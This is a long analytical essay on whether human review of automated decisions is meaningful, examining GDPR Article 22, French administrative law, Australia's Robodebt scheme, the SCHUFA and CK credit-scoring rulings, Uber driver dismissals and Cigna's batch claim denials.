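Lawyers have read Article 22's phrase "shall have the right not to be subject to" in two ways. Some took it as a right that a person has to invoke, so an organisation could automate a decision until somebody objected. Others took it as a prohibition, which makes the decision unlawful from the start unless an exception applies.

The article's wording and its position in the chapter on individual rights favour the first reading, but its structure favours the second. An exception for explicit consent would have little use if the article protected only people who had objected, because hardly anyone objects to a decision after explicitly agreeing to it. A practical argument also supports the second reading. People often do not know that a machine decided their case, and many who know will not complain. Djeffal points out that, under the first reading, an organisation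 might be tempted to break the rule in the hope that nobody would invoke it.

The national data protection authorities, acting together as the Article 29 Working Party, interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in guidelines adopted in February 2018, three months before the GDPR began to apply. The EU's Court of Justice later took the same view in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

### The regulators reject token involvement

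The guidelines of February 2018 also addressed the loophole that the word "alone" had created in the 1978 law. The Working Party said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still based solely on automated processing. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

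The guidelines already included three of the four conditions of meaningful review: authority, competence and information. They did not list the fourth, time, as a separate requirement, although someone with twelve seconds for each case can hardly consider all the relevant data.

Not everyone accepted this approach. In the academic debate that Djeffal describes, some commentators look at the reviewer's qualifications or actual influence and don't count an empty approval as a human decision. Others hold that the person who approved the result remains accountable for it even then. This view has some merit, since a clerk who could have read the file and didn't bother should not escape blame by pleading inattention. But it works badly for a clerk whose employer allowed no time to read anything. That clerk answers for a result they could not realistically have changed, while the employer keeps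 the machine's speed and still has a human name on the file. The Working Party's approach is better here because it puts the duty on the organisation that designed the review.

A refused applicant would find it hard to prove that a review was only a token one, because the evidence lies inside the organisation, in workloads, computer screens and unwritten expectations, and the applicant sees only the letter. Under the guidelines, organisations were supposed to record how far people are involved and at what stage, which helps a regulator who inspects the record but not an applicant who has never seen it. The guidelines also did not bind the courts, which would have to decide for themselves when a human had really made a decision.

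### France lets its administration automate

While the regulators were closing the gap, France was relaxing its own rule. The GDPR allows national law to authorise automated decisions, and in December 2017 the French government proposed a bill that would let public bodies decide individual cases by algorithm alone. Joissains, the Senate's rapporteur on the bill, observed in *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2018) that French law had prohibited such decisions until then.

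She saw three risks. A program may overlook circumstances that deserve attention because nobody programmed it to consider them. A system that sets its own criteria may make decisions for reasons nobody knows. Officials may use a program to make rules without following the proper procedure. Her example of the last was Admission post-bac, a national system that had ranked applicants to university courses by criteria with a fragile legal basis, which the government had never set out in a regulation or even made public. Officials, not the software, had chosen those criteria, but the software made their choice harder to see. She refused to accept that the administration should shift its responsibilities onto the machine and use technical complexity to hide its own choices.

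Joissains proposed allowing automated decisions only where software strictly applied legal rules to facts already established in another way. A program could calculate an allowance from a confirmed income but could not judge whether an applicant was deserving. The Senate's law committee adopted her amendment, but parliament left this limit out of the final law. Parliament kept other conditions, including a ban on using sensitive data and a requirement that people be able to appeal to the administration. The separate, stricter rule for courts also remained.

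Opponents took the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation before it comes into force. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess individual cases, and that with self-learning algorithms the administration would not even know which rules it had applied. On 12 June 2018 the Council upheld the provision, but only on conditions:

- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the administration must explain the main features of the algorithm to the person on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone.
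- When someone appeals, the administration may not rely exclusively on the algorithm again. A court can also require it to disclose how the algorithm works.
- The administration must understand and control the algorithm well enough to explain, in detail and in intelligible form, how it treated the person concerned. It may therefore not decide solely by means of an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval.

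The last condition allows some machine learning. A ministry could train a model, stop it from changing and approve it before using it. But the ministry would still have to explain in detail how the model had treated a particular person, which may be impossible for a model with millions of adjustable numbers.

The Council's position is close to the weaker form of the principle, in which a person need not make each decision but somebody must be able to answer for it. In theory, this may serve a citizen better than a signature from an official who does not understand the system. But the limit on self-learning systems applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis of the decision, so a public body that cannot explain its model could try to avoid the limit by having an official approve its decisions. The citizen's protection would then again depend on whether the official had actually assessed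 the decision.

The early record on disclosure was also poor. From September 2017, the law required public bodies to tell people when an algorithm had contributed to a decision about them. A year later, according to Kayser-Bril, journalists looked for cases of compliance and found none. By then, France's roughly 4,500 automatic speed cameras were recording more than 17 million offences a year. The agency that processes these offences did not say in its annual report how it met the duty, and it did not reply when asked.

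## Robodebt: Australia removes the human check

Australia had no general rule like Article 22 in 2015, when its government began using a computer system to work out which benefit recipients owed it money. Australians called the programme Robodebt. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that it raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

Robodebt's technology was crude. Carney thinks it is a stretch to call it automated decision-making, since the government had mostly taken an existing comparison of tax and benefit records and removed the staff who investigated the results. Robodebt is therefore good evidence of what those staff had contributed.

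### How averaging created debts

Australian law calculates benefits fortnight by fortnight, so recipients report what they earn in each one. The tax records that the government used gave a person's wages for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two:

1. The system divided the person's annual wages equally among the fortnights of the year.
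2. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
4. If the person failed to show this, the department demanded the supposed overpayment back.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the year's other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The system averages her A$26,000 in wages over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore counts A$1,000 as unreported income for each fortnight she spent on benefits, or A$13,000 in total, although she earned all her wages before she claimed anything.

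Her apparent debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. With A$1,000 of income, she would have been entitled to only A$50, so the department asks her to repay A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

The same arithmetic can hide a real overpayment. If she had secretly earned A$2,000 in each fortnight on benefits and nothing during the rest of the year, the system would have found only half of it. An annual average is evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight only if their earnings were steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours, particularly students, because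 the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. According to Carney, the government already held data that contradicted the assumption of steady incomes.

### What the staff had been doing

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer handled each case, usually contacting the recipient and asking third parties for information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, when a thorough search turned up too little information. Robodebt applied it to anyone who failed to respond, without an officer searching first. Two officials involved from the start told the commission that they saw no difference in principle between the two practices, and the commission accepted that they honestly believed this.

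Robodebt used the same formula as the officers had, but they had seldom needed it because their main contribution was to look for better evidence. Having an official approve each average before the letter went out would not have replaced that work. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for a job held as long ago as 2010–11, and the average was used against anyone who could not.

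The search also made the old process slow. Carney reports that the department had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while the automated system could raise that many in a week. The proposal projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion. Restoring the officers' work would have lost much of that saving. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the scheme's online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

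The consequences for recipients could be severe. In 2017 the government took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, although she had agreed to a payment plan. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that she then could not afford medical care for her daughter. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

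### Whose decisions they were

Under Australian law, these decisions still belonged to an official. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, listed in Services Australia's *Social Security Guide*, is headed "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". The Secretary heads a department. Because the program exercises the Secretary's power, a debt that nobody had looked at could still be the Secretary's decision.

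Other laws take the same approach. The *National Health Act 1953* lets the Secretary use computer programs "under the Secretary's control" for administrative action. In Britain, a section of social security law titled *Use of computers* allows a computer to make a minister's decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

Such provisions have a sensible purpose, which is to stop an official from arguing that the computer's output was nobody's decision and leaving a citizen with nothing to appeal against. But a provision like section 6A attributes every decision to an official in advance, even if that official knows nothing about the case. The official may have less contact with the case than the clerk who approved 300 loan refusals in an hour, because the clerk had a list of them.

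The department could also tell people that they appeared to owe money without making a decision they could challenge. A recipient could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal only after an official had made a decision for it to reconsider. Under a 1990 High Court ruling, *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond*, a decision generally means the final outcome of a process, not the steps leading to it. Carney reports that the department deliberately refused or delayed making a final decision, so recipients had to keep dealing with the department or give up.

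### Why responsible people did not stop it

Somebody was in charge at every stage of the scheme. Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister, was responsible for administering the social security laws. Senior officials ran the Department of Human Services and the Department of Social Services, the latter of which made the policy. In 2014, Social Services obtained legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

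The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled officials at Social Services in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. That March, the cabinet's budget committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

Whether Morrison should have noticed is disputed. A briefing he signed in February 2015 described averaging and, on the public inquiry's reading, warned that the law would need to change. A month later, the proposal indicated that no change was necessary. The inquiry questioned whether he had dishonestly avoided asking why, a suggestion the anti-corruption commission rejected in 2026. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, and the committee had been meeting for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Its members worked from finance department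 summaries and usually paid little attention to the proposals themselves. The head of Social Services had also signed this one off. The commission thought that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him they now understood better how the scheme complied with the law.

This convincingly answers the charge of dishonesty, which was the question before the commission, but it is less reassuring about ministerial approval. A minister who reads a summary, has dozens of proposals to get through and relies on someone else's signature lacks the information and time for meaningful review. The official who signed had relied on subordinates, some of whom Human Services had misled. Several people had approved the scheme by the time it reached the cabinet committee, but none had obtained the independent legal advice that, in the commission's view, would very likely have stopped it.

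After complaints in the press, Human Services paused the system in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government administration, examined it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, and it started again. The anti-corruption commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. She did not disclose that Human Services had assured her it would not use averaging and had then used it, so the Ombudsman could not properly judge the departments' conduct.

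The tribunal was harder to mislead, and its first tier ruled against the debts in about 210 cases. The government appealed none of these rulings, which Carney calls a form of gaming. First-tier hearings were private and their reasons unpublished, whereas an appeal would have produced a public ruling that the government might have had to apply to everyone. By accepting each defeat, officials could keep using the method in all the other cases. Only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, so the government could answer for individual decisions, lose, and still continue the scheme.

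A court finally ended the scheme. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. That November, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court made an order treating such a debt as legally irrational, because an average was not enough evidence to establish it. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone and later cancelled the existing ones. This public case about one woman's debt achieved more than 210 private rulings had done. But it succeeded only because the scheme was illegal. Carney doubts that a lawful scheme with the same errors would have ended under the old system without a change of government.

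### Who paid and who answered

The government had taken more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. Morrison, then prime minister, apologised for the scheme in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government settled a class action that year, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021. SBS values it at A$1.8 billion. Most of that seems to be refunds and cancelled debts, because Carney puts the total the government had to repay or write off at A$1.751 billion. Claimants appealed, arguing that the compensation was inadequate. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million, and the court approved this on 23 June 2026.

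Public money funded these payments, which met the state's liability but did not establish what ministers and officials had known. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement, called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" and said ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

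In August 2022, a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Its report of July 2023 found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's head, Catherine Holmes, on "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality". The commission's report gave the people who had received the debts by far their fullest explanation yet, almost four years after the scheme ended.

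Holmes put referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing future court cases. According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, 16 people went before the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of officials. Six people, including Morrison, were referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, saying essentially that an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). After complaints, the inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent lawyer reconsidered the referrals, and a deputy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2025. She held 35 days of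 private hearings.

Her report, published in March 2026, found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. The commission did not refer them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made to the commission could not be used in a criminal court. Both officials had already retired from the public service. The report agreed that serious maladministration had occurred, but distinguished it from corruption.

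In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison said the findings showed that his evidence about a longstanding practice of averaging was not untrue. The commission found that the practice had existed but considered it unnecessary to decide whether anyone had told him about it at the time.

The day after the report appeared, the attorney-general told parliament that all the investigations arising from the inquiry had finished. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The two officials were publicly exposed, which is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but this came eleven years after the cabinet committee's approval, too late to restrain anyone while the letters were going out.

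### The rules since the inquiry

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said departments that automate decisions should say so in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The attorney-general's department consulted on a framework in November 2024, including on what should count as a decision. In March 2026, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for legislation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

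Other reforms have gone further. Budget proposals must now address whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question. The Administrative Review Tribunal, created by a 2024 act, can publish anonymised reasons for important rulings that would once have stayed private. Its leaders can refer a recurring error to ministers or department heads, and a department has three months to report what it has done. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people. They need not reveal how the programs work. The government rejected the inquiry's proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, where crucial details of Robodebt had been hidden.

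The reforms would make it harder for a department to lose 210 cases in private and carry on, but they do less about errors that hardly anyone appeals against. Carney contrasts two later problems. In 2024 a tribunal panel found that the government had apparently allocated a person's earnings to the wrong benefit fortnights, and officials suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly. The second problem was in an automated system for cancelling unemployment payments, which had not complied with the law since April 2022. The department eventually paused the cancellations itself, but the new tribunal had never detected the problem.

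## SCHUFA and Uber: courts decide when a human has really decided

The government had removed the human reviewers from Robodebt, so there was no reviewers' work for a court to examine. A company accused of breaking Article 22, however, often replies that a person made the decision, and judges then have to find out whether that is true. The German credit agency SCHUFA said that its customers made the decisions, while Uber said that its own fraud staff did.

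### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy consumers are. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behavior to calculate a score, which is the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan.

The dispute began when SCHUFA passed negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. She is identified only as OQ in the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national judges. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added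 that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

It was natural for SCHUFA to say this, since it cannot refuse anyone a loan. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

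In December 2023 the CJEU answered that it could. The Court took the article's conditions one at a time:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Software had produced the score, and nobody disputed that this was profiling.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

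An agency that produces a score therefore makes an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to deal with the person. This reasoning largely avoids the question of whether anyone at the bank reviewed OQ's application, because the score itself counts as the decision, and the agency's software produces it before a bank clerk opens the file.

The Court reasoned this way because it saw a gap in the law's protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain to OQ how it had scored her. The bank might have had to, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, so OQ would have been left without an explanation. The score would also have fallen outside the restrictions in Article 22, even though it had practically settled her application.

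The ruling puts the duty to explain the score on SCHUFA, the company able to explain it. OQ might also want to know why a particular bank sets its minimum score where it does, and to get the loan, but SCHUFA can provide neither.

It also threatened SCHUFA's business. If the score is an automated decision, the agency may not produce it unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. Germany has a law on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was enough, because the law regulates the use of scores and not their production. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to Wiesbaden to decide this point.

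### How strongly is "strongly"?

The obvious objection to the ruling is that its test is vague. The CJEU took the words "draws strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's question. It also wrote of a score that "plays a determining role", but didn't say how to measure either. The phrase "almost all cases" comes from the Wiesbaden court's finding about what banks do, and isn't a threshold. A lender that turns down seven in ten applicants with low scores can't tell from the judgment whether it draws strongly on the scores.

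The test brings back part of the idea behind "predominantly", the word that negotiators had dropped from the GDPR, along with the difficulty of applying it. It also makes the agency's legal position depend on what its customers do. If one bank follows the score and another treats it as a minor factor, the same score is an automated decision in the first case and only information in the second. The agency may not know how each bank uses the score. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, says the judgment attracted attention because it extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score.

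Still, some vagueness was probably unavoidable. With a fixed percentage, lenders could have approved just enough low scorers to stay below it. The test is also clear in extreme cases like OQ's. The vagueness is a bigger problem for a company that has to know in advance whether it is breaking the law than for someone in OQ's position.

According to an article on Mondaq, the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person at the bank makes the final decision and really reflects on it, rather than merely pretending to. This would fit the regulators' 2018 guidelines. But the CJEU did not ask who had read OQ's application or how carefully. If a conscientious loan officer studied every file and still refused nearly everyone with a low score, the score would arguably still play a determining role.

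### What the company has to explain

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU considered what a company must tell someone after making an automated decision about them. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good.

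The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet gave CK some information and withheld the rest as a trade secret. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA judgment had not determined how far this right went.

The Court ruled in February 2025 that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. According to an article in Privacy Laws & Business (2025), the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person see which of their data the system used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation is meant to let the person understand the decision and challenge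 it.

This largely settles the scholars' argument over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. A formula with forty coefficients would be useless to the student whom a bank refused a small loan. If the bank told her that a short credit history had lowered her score, she could answer that she was a student and ask about the bank's student offer.

The Court did not say how to describe the "procedure and principles" of a complicated system. When a model combines thousands of factors, a short explanation may be misleading because it can easily leave out the combination that made the difference. In an earlier case about the automated screening of air passengers, the CJEU reasoned that the opacity of self-learning systems could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which would undermine that person's right to an effective remedy. It held that the passenger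 data rules, which required criteria set in advance, excluded such systems. The Court did not exclude opaque models in CK's case, so a credit agency may use one if it can find a way to explain the results.

The Court held that the right to data protection is not absolute and that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. But a company that claims secrecy may have to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. Dun & Bradstreet can therefore no longer decide alone what to withhold. The process is slower for CK, and she may have to trust a regulator's decision about material she has never seen, though the regulator probably understands a scoring model better than she does.

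By October 2025, national courts had referred two more cases about opaque software to the CJEU. A Bulgarian court asked whether a phone customer can demand an intelligible explanation of the algorithm behind her invoices, and whether judges can demand its source code. A Polish court asked whether a court can count as independent and impartial if its judges are assigned to cases by software whose workings nobody can check.

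### Uber's two reviewers

The Uber dispute concerned reviewers inside a single company. Uber had sent each of four drivers a message that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that only one of the messages specified the alleged fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, arguing that software had dismissed them.

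Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud. The program applied dozens of rules, and an operational risk team in Kraków then investigated. Under internal protocols, the team had to consider facts beyond the software's information. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this. The law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the judges concluded from Uber's explanation that there had been "meaningful human intervention". The procedure does sound good, because reviewers had further information to consider and the authority to clear a driver, and requiring two people to agree looks safer than relying on one clerk. In the published summaries, Uber's description does not include how long the reviewers spent on a case.

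The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, holding that Uber had decided by automated means alone for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to the summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver and based its decision on that conversation. The court found that Uber had failed to show that the manual investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act".

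Both courts heard much the same account of the team in Kraków. The District Court treated a description of the procedure as good evidence that people had followed it, while the Court of Appeal asked what the reviewers had done about these particular drivers. The Court of Appeal found only that Uber had not proved the reviewers had done anything that mattered, not that they had never opened the files. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release by the drivers' union ADCU, goes slightly further by reporting a finding that the review was "nothing more than a symbolic act".

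The Court of Appeal's approach helps drivers, who cannot see how a company reviews their cases. If the company must produce the evidence, failing to do so counts against it. This seems fair and places little burden on an honest company, since reviewers who really investigate will normally leave notes.

The court treated the remaining driver differently because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the drivers did not dispute. It found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened, even though the outcome matched the software's result. An interview is useful evidence because it is easier to prove than careful thought, but a company can also hold one without seriously considering the driver's answers.

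Because the interview meant that his dismissal was not fully automated, the driver did not win the information about automated decision-making that the court awarded to the other three. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation in this way. He argues that the wording of the GDPR also allows a broader reading, and that the Austrian data protection authority adopted one in 2020. When an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision, the person affected has just as much reason to want an explanation even if a human makes the final decision.

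For the other three, Metikoš explains, the court required companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level. A general description was not enough, because the drivers had to be able to understand the reasons. Uber objected that this would help fraudsters evade its checks and competitors copy them. The judges replied that these concerns could not justify withholding everything.

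They applied the same approach to Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers had asked about its fraud probability score, among other things. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), the lower court's 2021 judgment against Ola was the first in which a Dutch court recognised a right to have the logic of a fully automated decision explained.

### Penalties, a fine and a new lawsuit

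In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not given two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, what the Court of Appeal had ordered. ADCU reports that Uber had supplied only more information about its human review, which the appeal judges had already discounted, and had argued again that the dismissals were not automated. By then, penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. The judge suggested that Uber might be withholding information on purpose to avoid revealing how it makes its money.

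A much larger sanction followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or blocked them temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings.

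Uber disputes part of this. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that, according to Uber, fraud suspensions were usually brief and permanent deactivations were never automated. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. Even if staff in Kraków reviewed every suspension within days, drivers had already lost income before the review.

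Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a computer "should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are so serious. Her wording is close to the 1979 page's, but "on its own" does not rule out a computer deciding with somebody's help. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

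Drivers' groups now want to apply Article 22 to pay as well. In a Dutch collective action, summarised in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a foundation argues that Uber makes an unlawful automated decision whenever its system sets a driver's fee or chooses which driver gets a ride. Economists working for the foundation made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data were earning less per hour than before, losing €7,508 a year on average. These figures come from one side of the case. If the claim succeeds, the dispute over human review will extend to decisions that Uber makes too often for anyone to check one by one.

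### Ninety-eight out of a hundred

The SCHUFA ruling depends on how much weight the machine's output carried, whereas the Uber ruling depends on what the reviewers did. Suppose software recommends whether a delivery company should keep or dismiss each of 100 drivers, and a manager accepts 98 of the recommendations.

Under the SCHUFA test, a judge would need to know how often the manager followed recommendations to dismiss drivers, because the Wiesbaden court's finding concerned how often a bad score led to a refusal. Her overall agreement rate of 98 out of 100 looks damning but can mislead. Suppose the software recommended keeping 90 drivers and dismissing ten. If the manager's two disagreements both saved drivers from dismissal, she followed eight of the ten recommendations to dismiss. If she instead dismissed two drivers the software had recommended keeping, she followed all ten.

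A judge might also want to know what the manager would have decided without the software. The company could test this by giving her a sample of files with the recommendations removed. If she reached the software's answer 97 times in 100, the software would be changing very few of her decisions. If she reached it only 70 times, the recommendations would seem to change the outcome in more than a quarter of cases. The CJEU relied on how often refusals followed low scores and did not ask for such a comparison. A careful manager with accurate software could fail that test just because the two usually agree.

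She might escape on another ground, because the CJEU was worried about a case with three parties, in which the bank could not explain a score that another company had produced. An employer that runs its own software can't give that excuse, so a court could decide that the SCHUFA reasoning doesn't extend to it. The argument would be weaker if the employer bought its recommendations from a supplier that kept the method secret.

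Under the Uber test, it hardly matters that the manager agreed with the software 98 times. Uber's staff agreed with the software about the driver they interviewed, and the court still accepted that a person had intervened. The company would need evidence of what the manager did in individual cases, such as which files she opened, how long she spent on them, whether she spoke to the drivers before dismissing them and whether anything they said could have changed her mind. Her two disagreements would help much more if the notes showed that she had found something the software missed, such as a driver's low ratings all coming from one week of roadworks, than if she had only corrected two misspelt names.

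The two tests can also fail in opposite ways. The SCHUFA test would not catch a manager who rejected every second recommendation without opening a file, because she would be giving the software little weight, but she could not show a court that she had considered anyone's case. A company might pass the Uber test by adding a five-minute telephone call to every dismissal, without changing any outcome. The SCHUFA test is harder to satisfy this way, because a bank that wants to show it relies less on credit scores has to lend to some people with bad ones.

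## Cigna: doctors who signed off denials in batches

In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum into the American health insurer. According to internal records the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The Uber case lacked a figure for the time reviewers spent on each decision.

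### How PxDx works

Cigna calls the process PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". It begins after a patient has already had a test or treatment:

1. The patient's doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software compares the diagnosis with a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. The list for a vitamin D test has more than 200 codes.
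3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't match, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs the denials electronically, in batches, and Cigna sends each patient a letter with the doctor's name on it.

Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors signed the denials without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

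Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these letters. His doctor had suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

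PxDx saved money by making claims cheaper to deny. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to look for savings, led the team that developed it. He said insurers often paid small bills because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Normally, a nurse and then a medical director reviewed a claim, and a denial could cost the insurer a few hundred dollars.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying for every such test without review. A company presentation estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. If a traditional denial cost a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money by having its staff examine each claim, so the saving depended on the doctors not doing so.

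### Cigna's defence

Cigna replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 common, low-cost tests and procedures. It said it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and that no patient loses treatment, since the check happens after the care is given. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim, and providers in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim.

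These points reduce the harm a wrong denial can do, but they don't show that anyone reviewed it. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, Cigna must have put about five million claims through PxDx in those two months, but the dispute is only about the ones it denied. Faster payment also can't explain why Cigna added the nerve test, since it was already paying for that test without review.

Cigna also said that PxDx matches codes and involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. It is probably right about artificial intelligence, but a fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The label matters little to the patient, since simple methods can also do harm, and Robodebt needed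 nothing more advanced than division.

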